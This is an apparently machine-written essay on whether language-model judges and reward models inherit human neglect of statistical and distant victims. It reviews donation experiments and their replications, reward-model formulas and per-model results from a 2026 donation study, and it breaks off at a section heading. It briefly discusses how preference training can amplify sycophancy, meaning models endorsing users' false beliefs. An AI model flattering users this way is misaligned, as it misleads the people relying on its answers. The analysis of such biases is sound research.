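# Whether Language-Model Judges Inherit Human Neglect of Statistical and Distant Victims

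## Human neglect of statistical victims, and how models came to judge answers

People often give more to help one named sufferer than to help many anonymous ones, and they often care less about harm that happens far away. Economists and psychologists have debated the causes since the 1960s and, more recently, whether the tendency is as strong as early experiments suggested. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, now grade the answers of other language models, and developers train new models on those grades. A grader with the human tendency would underrate harm to people who appear in an answer only as a number, or who do not appear in it at all.

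Suppose the owner of a cold-storage warehouse asks a chatbot how to cut the electricity bill, and the chatbot drafts two answers. The first recommends running diesel generators during the expensive evening hours, which would save the owner $60,000 a year. The second recommends batteries and a different cooling schedule, which would save $20,000. The generators are legal, but their exhaust drifts over 40,000 neighbors and raises each one's yearly chance of a hospital stay by 1 in 10,000. That adds about four hospital stays a year, which at $30,000 each cost $120,000, or $3 per neighbor. This is three times the extra $40,000 the owner would save by choosing diesel over batteries. (The figures are invented.)

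The $120,000 is a third-party cost, meaning a harm or loss that an answer causes to people other than the user. The four future patients are statistical victims, people known only as part of a number or a described group.

### The donation experiments

The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in 1968 that the death of a particular person stirs anxiety, guilt and awe, and that most of this disappears when the death is a statistic. Experiments have tested a version of this idea called the identifiable victim effect, the tendency to give more help to a specific, described person than to a statistically described group in equal need.

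Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) ran the best-known test, reported in *Sympathy and callousness*. They paid 121 people at a Pennsylvania university $5 each for an unrelated survey, then gave each a letter inviting them to donate some of the money to the charity Save the Children. Some letters contained facts about starvation in Africa, while others contained a picture of a little girl and a few lines about her. Every letter included the same assurance that donations would go toward the food crisis in Southern Africa and Ethiopia, so the girl's story did not change how the donations would be used. People who saw the girl gave $2.83 on average, and people who read the facts gave $1.17.

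Half of the participants first read a short lesson on research showing that people react more strongly to specific individuals than to statistics. Gifts prompted by the girl then fell to $1.36, while gifts prompted by the facts stayed at $1.26. The lesson removed the inconsistency, but only by making people less generous. Small and colleagues also tried indirect methods, such as printing the statistics next to the girl's story, and these too reduced gifts prompted by the girl without increasing gifts prompted by the facts.

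The usual explanation is that a vivid individual arouses sympathy that a statistic does not. The evidence for it in this experiment is weaker than its fame suggests. Participants' ratings of their own feelings did not differ reliably between the two letters, but those feelings correlated more strongly with giving among people who saw the girl without the lesson (.55) than in the other conditions (.33 to .39).

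A picture of a girl also shows her age, sex and face, and donors may be responding to those details rather than to identification itself. Small and Loewenstein (2003) had already avoided this problem in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*. They gave 76 students $10 each, had half of them lose it by drawing a card, and let each student who kept the money share it with one who had lost it. Some givers drew their partner's number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it afterwards. Nobody learned anything about the partner. The first group gave $3.42 on average, and the second gave $2.12. Small and Loewenstein then asked 234 people in Pittsburgh to support a house for a needy family through Habitat for Humanity. Gifts averaged $2.93 when people read in the letter that the charity had already chosen the family, and $2.33 when they read that it had not yet chosen.

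Jenni and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining the “Identifiable Victim Effect”*, discussed four possible reasons why identifying a victim might matter to a donor. Identified victims are more vivid; their misfortune is certain rather than probable; people judge it after the event, when blame is easier to assign; and an identified victim is the whole group at risk, one out of one. Their tests strongly supported only the last reason, which connects identification to a second line of research, on how people respond to numbers.

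### Numbers and distance

In 2005, the Israeli psychologists Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov tested whether identifying victims also raises help for a group. They told participants about either one sick child or eight who needed a costly treatment, and gave some participants the children's names, ages and pictures. *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) reports the average offers in the original study's currency. People offered 53 for one identified child and 36 for one unidentified child. They offered 30 for eight identified children and 45 for eight unidentified ones, though chance could explain that second gap. Psychologists use the term "singularity effect" for the pattern in which identification raises help for a single victim but not for a group. Each average came from fewer than about 30 people, and the spread of offers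 was as large as the averages.

Psychophysical numbing concerns larger totals. Each further victim adds less to concern as the total grows, much as one more lamp matters less in a bright room than in a dark one. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1996), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, borrowed the mathematics from the study of the senses, where felt magnitude S follows a power of the physical magnitude N:

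S = k · N^β, with β usually below 1.

If β is 0.5, a light four times as intense looks only twice as bright. If β were also 0.5 for deaths, a value used here only for illustration, saving 1,000 lives would feel about eight times as valuable when the death toll fell from 2,000 to 1,000 as when it fell from 99,000 to 98,000.

In their first experiment, 54 students took the role of a government official comparing four programs. Two of the programs would supply clean water to Rwandan refugees, and each would save 4,500 lives, one in a camp of 11,000 people and the other in a camp of 250,000. At first, the students compared each water program only with a road program and a jobs program. On a scale from −6 to +6, they favored the small-camp program by 0.45 on average and disfavored the large-camp program by 0.20. When asked directly at the end, 44 percent said that saving lives in the smaller camp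 was better, 42 percent had no preference and 14 percent chose the larger camp. Only one student mentioned riots, which a scarce supply of water could start in a large camp, and seven mentioned contagion, which could be faster there. Either might be a sensible reason to prefer the small camp, but several of the seven used contagion as an argument for the larger one.

Scope neglect is the limiting case, in which a judgment barely changes with the number of people affected and β is close to zero. The standard illustration is a 1993 survey in which William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to keep migrating birds from dying in oil ponds. The average answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000.

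Psychological distance is how remote a person or event seems in space, time, social relation or likelihood. Its effect can depend on whether the victim is identified, which matters for strangers affected by a chatbot's advice. Kogut, Ritov and colleagues (2018), in *How far is the suffering?*, surveyed 135 current and former students of the University of Padua a week after the 2016 earthquake in central Italy. Some read about Giovanni, a young man who had lost his home, and others read the same account of many young people. Willingness to donate fell as the disaster felt more distant among those who read about the group, but not among those who read about Giovanni. Distance in kilometers did not predict willingness to donate, and people who did not want to give might have reported feeling distant for that reason.

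A second study removed this doubt by assigning participants a distance. Kogut and colleagues asked 215 Israeli students to imagine a sick child from their neighborhood, town or country. The students offered less to an unidentified child as distance increased, but their offers to a child with a name and picture did not change. The researchers used a one-tailed test for this interaction, which halves the p-value, but the two-tailed value would still be about .018. They report that a third study, with real money and a sick student identified only by initials, supports the same conclusion. On this evidence, distance and anonymity compound each other, so a person who is both far away and unnamed receives the least.

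### How well the human findings have held up

Most of these experiments were small, and larger ones have cast doubt on several of their results. Lee and Feeley combined 41 studies in *The identifiable victim effect* (2016) and found an overall correlation of .05 between identifying a victim and helping. That equals a Cohen's d of about 0.10, where d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the responses. Detecting an effect that small reliably takes about 3,000 participants. The effect appeared reliably mainly with single victims, especially when the appeal for money showed a photograph of a poor child. In *Narrative over Numbers*, a donation experiment on 16 language models, Raiyan (2026) uses 0.10 as the human benchmark for a single victim and puts the effect for groups near zero.

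The true correlation may be even smaller than 0.10. Maier and colleagues reanalyzed the same studies, corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, and found a correlation of .002. Majumder and colleagues, who report this reanalysis, add that the three studies with the most statistical power, including one with 12,802 participants, all showed effects close to zero. Maier's team also ran its own preregistered version of the experiment with the little girl, publicly committing to its methods and analysis before collecting data. The open-science group FORRT lists this attempt as failed in its replication atlas, under *Sympathy and callousness*, with an effect of .000 and a confidence interval whose upper limit is .003.

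The singularity effect did not replicate either. Majumder and colleagues repeated Kogut and Ritov's second study with American participants recruited online. They analyzed data from 1,835 people, including 930 in the four original conditions. Out of an imaginary $5, those 930 offered an average of $2.75 for one identified child, $2.85 for one unidentified child, $2.72 for eight identified children and $2.70 for eight unidentified ones. One weakness is that the photographs may have identified the children less well than good ones would. Kogut and Ritov supplied their photographs but warned that the images were distorted and advised against using them. The replicators used them anyway to stay close to the original study.

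Nationality did make a difference in the same study. People offered $2.22 for eight identified Russian children and $2.80 for eight identified American ones, so identifying the children did not remove the effect of social distance. This is in tension with the 2018 result that identification protects distant victims, but the two designs differ. Kogut and colleagues deliberately avoided any distinction between "us" and "them", and Majumder and colleagues had no comparison group of unidentified Russian children.

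The evidence for numbing is more mixed. In *Numbing or sensitization?* (2021), Ziano, Xiao and colleagues tried to replicate the first two refugee studies. FORRT's entry on *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* lists the outcome as mixed. Three attempts failed to reproduce the first study, and in all three, participants were more sensitive when more people were at risk. Majumder and colleagues list other recent results in which larger numbers drew more help, including an experiment where three adults received more than one did. *Evaluating Affective Objectives* (2026) extends the doubts to video. Its 460 participants watched a video based on data, a personal story or both, and none of the statistical models for five helping-related feelings reached significance. People who saw the personal story did report being slightly more upset than people who saw the data (3.4 against 3.1). The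 sample was a little smaller than the study's plan required.

Real money might explain part of the conflict, since Small and colleagues gave participants dollar bills, whereas the large failed replications asked about imaginary donations. It cannot explain all of the conflict, because Kogut and Ritov's second study also used imaginary donations and found the effect. Studies of imaginary donations are the closer comparison for language models, which have no money of their own to give up, and the large human studies of this kind found almost no effect. A model with a sizable identifiable victim effect would therefore be exaggerating the average person's behavior rather than copying it. It might still be copying human writing, because a great many charity appeals and news stories focus on one child, whether or not they work.

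### When favoring an identified person is defensible

Small and colleagues argue that there is no correct amount to give, so the only bias is in caring inconsistently. They do not claim that $2.83 was too much or $1.17 too little. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues take a firmer position, writing that in most circumstances "a life is a life" and saving 200 people is worth twice as much as saving 100, however many others remain in danger.

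Some ethicists reject that arithmetic. In 1986 the bioethicist Albert Jonsen coined the phrase "rule of rescue" for the sense of duty to save an identifiable person in visible danger, even when no budget would justify the cost. Doctors do something similar. *The Critical Link Between Tangibility and Generosity* describes a 1990 study by Redelmeier and Tversky in which physicians recommended more attentive care, such as an extra low-cost test or a visit in person instead of a phone call, when deciding about one patient than when setting policy for patients in general. A doctor can defend at least some of that difference because she has taken on a duty to the patient in front of her.

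A more theoretical defense comes from contractualism, the view that an action must be justifiable to each affected person individually. In T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), a technician named Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station, suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuing him means interrupting a World Cup match that a vast audience is watching. Scanlon holds that we should rescue Jones at once, however large the audience, because no single viewer has a complaint comparable to his. Some contractualists extend this reasoning to risk, arguing that someone who faces near-certain death has a stronger claim than any one of 40,000 people who each face a 1 in 10,000 risk. Critics reply that about four of the 40,000 will still be harmed, and that the harm is just as serious even though nobody could identify the victims in advance.

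In the warehouse case, the owner stands to lose $40,000 and each neighbor an expected $3. A strict contractualist who compares these losses one by one and in advance might accept the diesel generators. They become much harder to accept if we add up the neighbors' losses or look at the four patients after the event. A preference for the diesel answer therefore doesn't show that a grader is biased, because the grader may have taken one side in a live philosophical dispute.

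None of these defenses justifies being swayed by a photograph, though. They also don't easily justify donors' response to the Habitat for Humanity letters, since one family would get the house in either case and donors knew equally little about which one. A verdict is better described as biased when it changes with such details while the size, severity and likelihood of the harm stay the same. Most ethicists would also call it biased if it didn't change when four equally serious hospital stays became 400, though a minority, following John Taurek's 1977 essay *Should the Numbers Count?*, would disagree. A fair test of a grader therefore has to change only the description or the number of victims.

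### How a language model judges an answer

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) asked to score an answer or choose the better of two. A developer writes a prompt containing the user's question, the answer or answers, and the criteria for a good answer, such as accuracy and helpfulness. The model writes a response, sometimes giving its reasoning first, and a short program extracts the verdict.

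In the simplest setup, the judge sees one answer and returns a number, such as 8 out of 10. Psychologists call rating one item alone separate evaluation. In joint evaluation, the rater compares several items side by side, as a judge does when it reads both warehouse answers and picks one. The method can change how people rate. In the refugee experiment, 22 students said, when asked directly, that the two camps were equally good places to save lives, yet even these students had rated the small-camp program higher when each camp came up separately. A judge that scores the diesel answer alone has no cleaner plan to compare it with. Reading both answers provides one, but if neither mentions the exhaust, the judge still has to account for the neighbors unprompted. Judges have other known weaknesses, such as favoring longer answers or whichever answer comes first.

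Developers use these verdicts to compare finished models, and also to train new ones. For training, they collect a large set of questions, have a model write two answers to each, and ask the judge which answer is better. The resulting choices are AI feedback: preference labels produced by a language model and used to train another model. The developers then usually train a reward model on the labels. This is a model that gives any answer a score, r, and the standard recipe links scores to choices by

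P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. If the judge picks the diesel answer in 60 percent of cases like the warehouse, the formula matches that rate when the diesel answer scores about 0.41 higher than the battery answer. Finally, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) changes the chatbot so that it writes higher-scoring answers.

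People originally supplied the labels, in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Hiring people to compare answers is slow and expensive, and in December 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described a partial substitute in *Constitutional AI*. They had a model criticize and revise its own answers using a short list of written principles. Then they had a model choose between pairs of answers according to a principle, and used its choices as training labels for harmlessness. People still supplied the labels for helpfulness. In 2023 a team at Google compared AI and human labels on tasks such as summarizing Reddit posts. Human evaluators showed no clear preference between summaries from a model trained on AI labels and one trained on human labels, and they preferred each to a baseline trained on neither about 70 percent of the time. That result made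 AI feedback look like a workable replacement for human labels. But a summary of a Reddit post rarely affects third parties, so the comparison did not test how human or AI raters weigh harm to them.

A language model can face choices that affect statistical victims in different roles. It acts as a decision-maker when a researcher gives it an imaginary $5 to donate, and as a judge when it picks between the two warehouse answers. A chatbot trained on such picks can absorb the judge's priorities through the reward model, even if it has never judged anything itself. Good behavior in one role does not guarantee good behavior in another. For example, a model that would donate its $5 sensibly might still choose the diesel generators when instructed to reward helpfulness. The judge's label usually records only which answer won, so if the judge makes the same choice whether the exhaust causes four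 hospital stays or 400, the two cases enter the training data with identical labels.

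## How a rater's neglect could reach a model that judges

A judge that wrongly prefers the diesel generators may have missed that the exhaust reaches anyone, or it may have counted the 40,000 neighbors but given them too little weight. Both failures produce the same label, but they have different causes and need different fixes.

### A simple model of neglect

A formula makes the difference easier to see, though it is only an illustration. Suppose an answer gives the user a benefit u and costs each of N outsiders an amount c, in the same units. An evaluator, whether a person or a model, gives the answer the score

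V = u − q · k · c · N^r.

Here q is the chance that the evaluator notices the cost, k is a discount for distance, and r is the exponent that describes the evaluator's response to numbers. (This exponent was written β in the psychophysical numbing formula, and r does not mean a reward model's score here.) An impartial evaluator has q = k = r = 1 and subtracts the full cost, c · N. Naming a victim might raise q, because a described person is harder to overlook, or k, because she seems closer.

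Let u = 5, c = 0.01 and N = 1,000, and let the alternative answer be worth zero. The total harm, cN, is 10, so an impartial evaluator scores the answer at −5. Under the logistic rule that developers use to train reward models, also called the Bradley-Terry model, this evaluator chooses the answer with probability 1 / (1 + e^5), or about 0.007. A numbed evaluator with r = 0.5 perceives a harm of 0.01 × √1,000, or about 0.32, and chooses the same answer with probability of about 0.99. The impartial evaluator prefers the alternative once the answer affects more than 500 people, while the numbed evaluator does so only above 250,000.

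*The More Who Die, the Less We Care*, by Bhatia, Walasek and colleagues, cites a 1999 study that found a still lower exponent, 0.32, for people's sensitivity to deaths in wars. At 0.32, the answer would have to affect about 270 million people before the evaluator rejected it. Attempts to replicate numbing have had mixed results, so 0.32 is better read as one estimate than as a constant of human judgment.

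Multiplying the cost by q gives an average over many readings. In any single reading, a judge either takes the cost into account or doesn't, so overlooking a cost differs from discounting it. If distance removes a fifth of the cost (k = 0.8), the judge counts a cost of 8 every time and picks the harmful answer in about 5 percent of readings. If the judge instead misses the cost completely in a fifth of readings, it picks the harmful answer in nearly all of those and almost none of the others, or about 20 percent overall.

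A researcher can separate the two failures by adding a sentence that explicitly states the harm to the victims. This pushes q toward 1, so most of the neglect that remains must come from k or r. The researcher can then test k by changing only the victims' location, and r by changing only their number.

### Inheriting, amplifying, correcting and overcorrecting

Whether a judge inherits human neglect depends on how it compares with people who rated the same answers. A judge inherits neglect if its q, k or r falls below 1 by about as much as the human raters' value does. It amplifies neglect if its value is further below 1, and corrects neglect if its value is closer to 1. It overcorrects if its k or r exceeds 1, so that harm to distant victims gets more than full weight, or perceived harm grows faster than the number of victims. Because q is a probability, it can't exceed 1, but a judge can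 make the corresponding mistake by penalizing an answer for harm that doesn't exist.

The table applies these terms to the example above, assuming a human rater with r = 0.5 and changing only the judge's r.

| Judge's r | Compared with the human rater | Perceived cost | Chance of picking the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Amplifies | 0.08 | 0.993 |
| 0.5 | Inherits | 0.32 | 0.991 |
| 0.8 | Partly corrects | 2.5 | 0.92 |
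| 0.9 | Partly corrects | 5.0 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | Fully corrects | 10 | 0.007 |
| 1.2 | Overcorrects | 40 | Almost 0 |

A single case like this one is a poor test. It can barely distinguish amplification from inheritance, and a judge with an exponent of 0.8 still picks the harmful answer 92 percent of the time, even though its exponent has moved more than halfway to 1. Overcorrection also looks like good judgment here, because rejecting the answer is right. It would show only with a larger benefit, such as u = 20, where an impartial evaluator would accept the harm of 10 but a judge with an exponent of 1.2 would still reject the answer. A good test therefore varies N or u until the judge's verdict changes.

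Because a language model doesn't get tired, it may notice more costs than a hurried person would (a higher q), but it may still respond less to the number of victims (a lower r). Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* that human raters can miss subtle errors in long answers. Careful comparison also takes time. Their 20 graduate-level researchers averaged 7.3 minutes per pair when the answers came from models of clearly different ability, and 10.4 minutes when one model had written both.

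### Four routes to a judge

A language-model judge could acquire this neglect from its training text, the human labels used to train it, its instructions or the format of the cases it is given.

Neglect could first reach a model during pre-training, when the model learns to predict the next word in a vast body of human-written text. Bhatia and colleagues looked for numbing in such text. They searched 1.8 million *New York Times* articles, 5.5 million online news articles and 73 million Reddit comments for a number followed by a phrase about dying, then measured the emotional tone of more than 100,000 such mentions. As death tolls rose, the language became less negative and less intense, and expressed less fear and anger. Tone is only indirect evidence of how much writers value lives, and Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot capture a writer's own emotions.

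News coverage may also teach a model to treat some groups of victims as individuals and others as crowds. *Media Coverage of War Victims* (2025) analyzed over 14,000 articles from the first year of the war in Gaza. It found that Western outlets were more likely to portray Israeli victims as identifiable individuals, while Palestinian victims appeared mainly as undifferentiated groups.

The same text includes cost-benefit analyses, philosophical arguments for impartiality and psychology papers about numbing, so pretraining could also teach a model to avoid the bias. If pretraining is the main source of neglect, it should appear before any further training. Judges built on the same pretrained model should also show similar neglect when developers train them on different labels. The same applies to reward models, because developers usually build them from pretrained language models. *Reward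 Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) found that some differences in values between base models persisted after training on identical preference data.

Human labels are another possible source of the neglect. A person who compares two answers usually suffers none of the harm they might do to outsiders, and a reward model learns to reproduce that person's choices. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when a bias in labels produces a biased reward model. They studied sycophancy, the tendency to endorse a user's false belief, but the same mathematics applies to answers that harm outsiders. Each pair of a harmful and a harmless answer has some log-odds that raters prefer the harmful one. A reward model that fits the raters' choices exactly will give harmful answers higher scores on average if,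 and only if, the average of these log-odds over all such pairs is positive.

This average can hide neglect. Suppose raters prefer the harmful answer 60 percent of the time in nine pairs, where the harm is spread thinly, and 1 percent of the time in a tenth, where the harm is flagrant. The average log-odds is about −0.09, so the reward model scores harmless answers slightly higher on average, even though it scores the harmful answer higher in nine of the ten pairs.

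Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that labels are more sycophantic when raters judge answers to their own questions. Such raters have an additional reason for bias when an answer would benefit them but harm other people.

A reward model can also learn the wrong reason for raters' choices. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that some superficial features appeared at different rates in the answers people chose and those they rejected, which can lead reward models to rely on those features. In tests that isolated the features, the models disagreed with the human majority 39.4 percent of the time. If raters rejected answers that mentioned the neighbors only because those answers were long-winded, a reward model might learn to penalize any mention of neighbors.

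If labels are the main source, neglect should grow during preference training and vary with the set of labels. It should also shrink if raters told to consider outsiders relabel the same answers. To separate the influence of pre-training from that of later data, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, trained all four combinations of two pretrained models and two sets of training data. They repeated the process with three random seeds to measure the effect of chance. Across 32 cognitive biases, models that shared a base resembled each other more than models that shared later data, which suggests that pre-training had the larger influence. However, the later data consisted of example instructions and responses, not preference labels.

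A judge may also neglect outsiders because nobody told it to consider them. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), a Google comparison of AI and human labels, each request to the judge began with a preamble. In one version, the researchers essentially asked which answer was better, while another resembled the detailed instructions that human raters usually receive. To have the judge reason before choosing between summaries, they asked it to consider qualities such as coherence, accuracy and coverage. Those criteria suit summaries, but a judge that faithfully applied them to the warehouse question would favor a clear and accurate explanation of how to run the generators, and so would behave as if q were close to zero.

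If neglect comes from a judge's instructions, rewriting the criteria should change it without further training, and different models should show similar neglect under the same criteria. Letting a judge write its own criteria may not solve the problem. Feng and colleagues found that this made verdicts depend on the order of the answers 16.1 percent less often and reduced contradictions within rankings by 11.0 percent. But these results measure consistency, and a judge could consistently ignore the same victims.

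Finally, the format itself leaves outsiders out. Feng and colleagues define a pairwise judge as a function

J(Q, A₁, A₂),

where Q is the question and A₁ and A₂ are the two answers. The question expresses what the user wants, and both answers address the user. Unless one of these texts mentions the exhaust, the judge has to infer that the neighbors exist. Human raters who see only the same texts face the same difficulty.

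If the format is responsible, adding a sentence about the exhaust without changing the criteria should sharply reduce neglect in both models and people. A researcher could test that sentence and criteria rewritten to mention outsiders, separately and together, to see which the judge needs. If the sentence helps only once the criteria mention outsiders, the judge had the information but its instructions made it irrelevant. If the new criteria help only when the sentence is present, the judge was failing to infer the harm.

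### Why more labels don't remove a shared bias

Collecting more labels reduces random error, because one rater's misclick in favor of an answer tends to cancel another's misclick against it. It doesn't remove a bias that the raters share. Suppose impartial raters would split evenly between two answers, but a shared neglect of outsiders raises support for the harmful one to 53 percent. With 100 independent labels, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so the bias is hard to detect. With 10,000 labels, the standard error falls to 0.5 points, and the average settles near 53 percent instead of 50.

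*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes this in general terms. If a fraction f of labels comes from raters whose preference is shifted by δ, the average moves by f · δ however many labels there are. Correlation between raters doesn't change this shift, but it reduces the amount of independent information in the labels. In the paper's example, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as about 48 independent raters. The paper concerns stressed human raters and proposes a hypothesis with illustrative numbers, so it is not evidence that real labels contain this bias.

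Developers sometimes use a panel of different models in the hope that their mistakes will cancel. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The effective number of independent votes among n judges is

n / (1 + (n − 1)φ),

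where φ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. Kohli measured φ at 0.39, which makes nine judges worth 2.18 independent votes and caps even an unlimited panel at about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time and the best single judge 71.8 percent, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94 percent. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap across the datasets Kohli tried.

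In another test, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones, and that varying the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate shared errors. Neither experiment measured neglect of outsiders, but both are reasons not to treat a unanimous panel as strong evidence that a harm is negligible.

Neglect that people and models share is even harder to find. Kohli counted a verdict as an error when it differed from the human majority, and Lee and colleagues measured their judge's accuracy by its agreement with human preferences. If most people overlook the exhaust, a judge is marked correct for overlooking it too and wrong for noticing it.

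### How training can enlarge a small bias

A slight bias can grow when a model turns it into labels. If people split 53 to 47 in favor of the harmful answer, their labels preserve that narrow margin. A model with the same lean that always reports the answer it thinks is probably better would choose the harmful one every time it saw the case. Lee and colleagues used the judge's probabilities as labels, such as 0.6 to 0.4, which preserves the strength of the preference.

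Training a chatbot to earn high scores can enlarge the bias again. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Without it, as Srivastava and Aggarwal (2026) explain in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, a chatbot may degenerate into gibberish that exploits flaws in the reward. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each answer by

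exp(score / λ),

where λ is the strength of the penalty, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that moving a preference from 50 to 53 percent raises the harmful answer's relative score by about 0.12. Suppose the chatbot originally wrote the two answers equally often and nothing else separated their scores. After training, it would write the harmful answer 53 percent of the time with λ = 1, 77 percent with λ = 0.1, and 92 percent with λ = 0.05. (These values of λ are illustrative.) If it had originally written the harmful answer only 1 percent of the time, it would reach about 10 percent with λ = 0.05.

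The same process can also reduce neglect, depending on which answers score higher. Shapira and colleagues tested this for sycophancy. For each question that contained a user's mistake, they had public reward models score 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions. They then had a chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on those where correcting answers had scored higher. By the same logic, training a chatbot to raise its scores from a judge would make it spare the warehouse's neighbors more often if answers that spared them scored higher.

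## Donation experiments: a named child against a described group

A preprint that Raiyan posted in April 2026 is the most direct test so far of whether language models favor identified victims. It adapts the donation experiment of Small and colleagues and several related studies for 16 models, and reports 51,955 valid answers across ten experiments. In every experiment, the model decides what to do with imaginary money and never grades an answer, so the results show at most what priorities a model might bring to grading.

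### An imaginary $5

Each prompt in the main experiment put the model in the position of the original participants, who had $5 from a survey and could donate it to Save the Children. It then read either a story about one child or a paragraph of statistics. In one version of the story, the child was Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali who faced starvation. The statistics included the more than three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi. The model chose a whole number of dollars to donate, rated five reactions such as sympathy on a scale from 1 to 5, and explained its choice. Unlike the people in the original experiment, it saw no photograph.

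Raiyan reworded each text so that the results would not depend on one phrasing. The method section describes three paraphrases, but an appendix lists five children and five versions of the statistics. Each model also answered at two settings of temperature, which controls how much chance affects its choice of words. Raiyan ran each prompt three times at 0, where the model nearly always picks the most likely next word, and ten times at 0.7, where the answers can vary.

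The story and the statistics differ in more than whether the victim is identified. The story included a promise that the money would go to Rokia and change her life for the better, while the statistics included nothing about what a gift would achieve. A model could therefore give more to Rokia because of the promised benefit rather than because she is identified. None of the ten experiments uses Small and Loewenstein's cleaner design, in which donors knew only whether the recipient had already been chosen.

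### Why the average is a poor guide to any one model

In Experiment 1, the models gave $4.06 on average to an identified child and $3.79 in response to the statistics. Raiyan reports a pooled Cohen's d of 0.223, based on 3,726 valid answers. For individual models, d ranged from 1.56 to −0.85, where a negative value means the model gave more in response to the statistics. The table shows ten of the 16 models.

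| Model | Developer | Identified child | Statistics | d overall | d at temperature 0 | d at temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 | 0.20 | Undefined |
| GPT-OSS-120B | OpenAI | $4.72 | $3.12 | 1.55 | −0.39 | 2.64 |
| LLaMA 3 70B Instruct | Meta | $5.00 | $4.01 | 1.38 | 2.73 | 1.14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | $5.00 | $4.13 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.11 |
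| LLaMA 3 70B Base | Meta | $3.11 | $2.25 | 0.47 | Not reported | 0.41 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | $4.29 | $3.89 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | $5.00 | $5.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 | −0.68 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | $2.80 | $3.10 | −0.43 | 0.00 | −0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | $3.27 | $3.95 | −0.85 | 0.44 | −1.57 |

Nine of the 16 models gave more to the identified child, five gave more in response to the statistics, and two gave the full $5 every time. The simple average of the 16 values of d is 0.37, and their standard deviation is 0.78. If a developer picked another model from the same population to use as a judge, a rough 95 percent prediction interval for its d would run from −1.3 to 2.1, which includes strong preferences in either direction.

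Even the average is uncertain. Raiyan's results by model cover only 1,823 of the 3,726 answers. The results by temperature cover all of them and imply donations of about $3.55 for an identified child and $3.38 for statistical victims, which would make d about 0.13, not 0.223. Experiments 2, 4 and 6 mainly test ways to change the effect, but each includes a plain comparison as a control, where d was about 0.35, 0.14 and 0.15.

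The direction of the effect changed with temperature for several models. GPT-5.2 gave somewhat more to the identified child at temperature 0 but much more in response to the statistics at 0.7. GPT-OSS-120B did the reverse. Claude Opus 4.6 favored statistical victims only at temperature 0, and DeepSeek-R1 favored them only at 0.7. Kimi K2.5 has the largest effect in the study, but it is based on only 35 answers. Its d at 0.7 is undefined because it gave $5 to every identified child and $3 in response to every set of statistics, so the standard deviation within each condition is zero.

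The study may also contain much less information than its number of trials suggests. Thirteen models gave 50 answers per condition at temperature 0.7, and all their averages are multiples of 20 cents. That pattern would arise if each model received five versions of a text ten times each and always gave the same whole-dollar answer to the same version. Answers that varied from run to run would usually produce averages that aren't multiples of 20 cents, such as $3.14.

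The effect sizes fit the same explanation. Claude's effect size of −0.68 at temperature 0 is exactly what results if one of the five stories drew $2 and the other four stories and all five sets of statistics drew $3. GPT-5.2's −1.57 at temperature 0.7 fits donations of $3 for every story and $3, $3, $4, $5 and $5 for the five sets of statistics. If we treat GPT-5.2's donations as five answers against five, the difference just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Raiyan treats repeated runs as replicates in the pooled analysis, but the p-values for individual models match calculations that count every answer as independent.

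The $5 limit also prevented the experiment from detecting any stronger preference in the five models that gave the full amount to every identified child. Excluding the two models that always gave $5 raises the pooled d to 0.265.

A model that always gives $5 may still respond to victims. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested whether models attribute better moral character to a victim than to someone who has not been harmed. On a nine-point scale, Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the victim 1.9 points higher, the largest difference of any model. DeepSeek V3.1 rated the victim 0.5 points higher, close to the human result. In a second scenario, the difference fell to 1.1 points for Gemini and to zero for DeepSeek. This bias differs from the one Raiyan studied, but it also varied widely between models and scenarios.

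### Does instruction tuning enlarge the effect?

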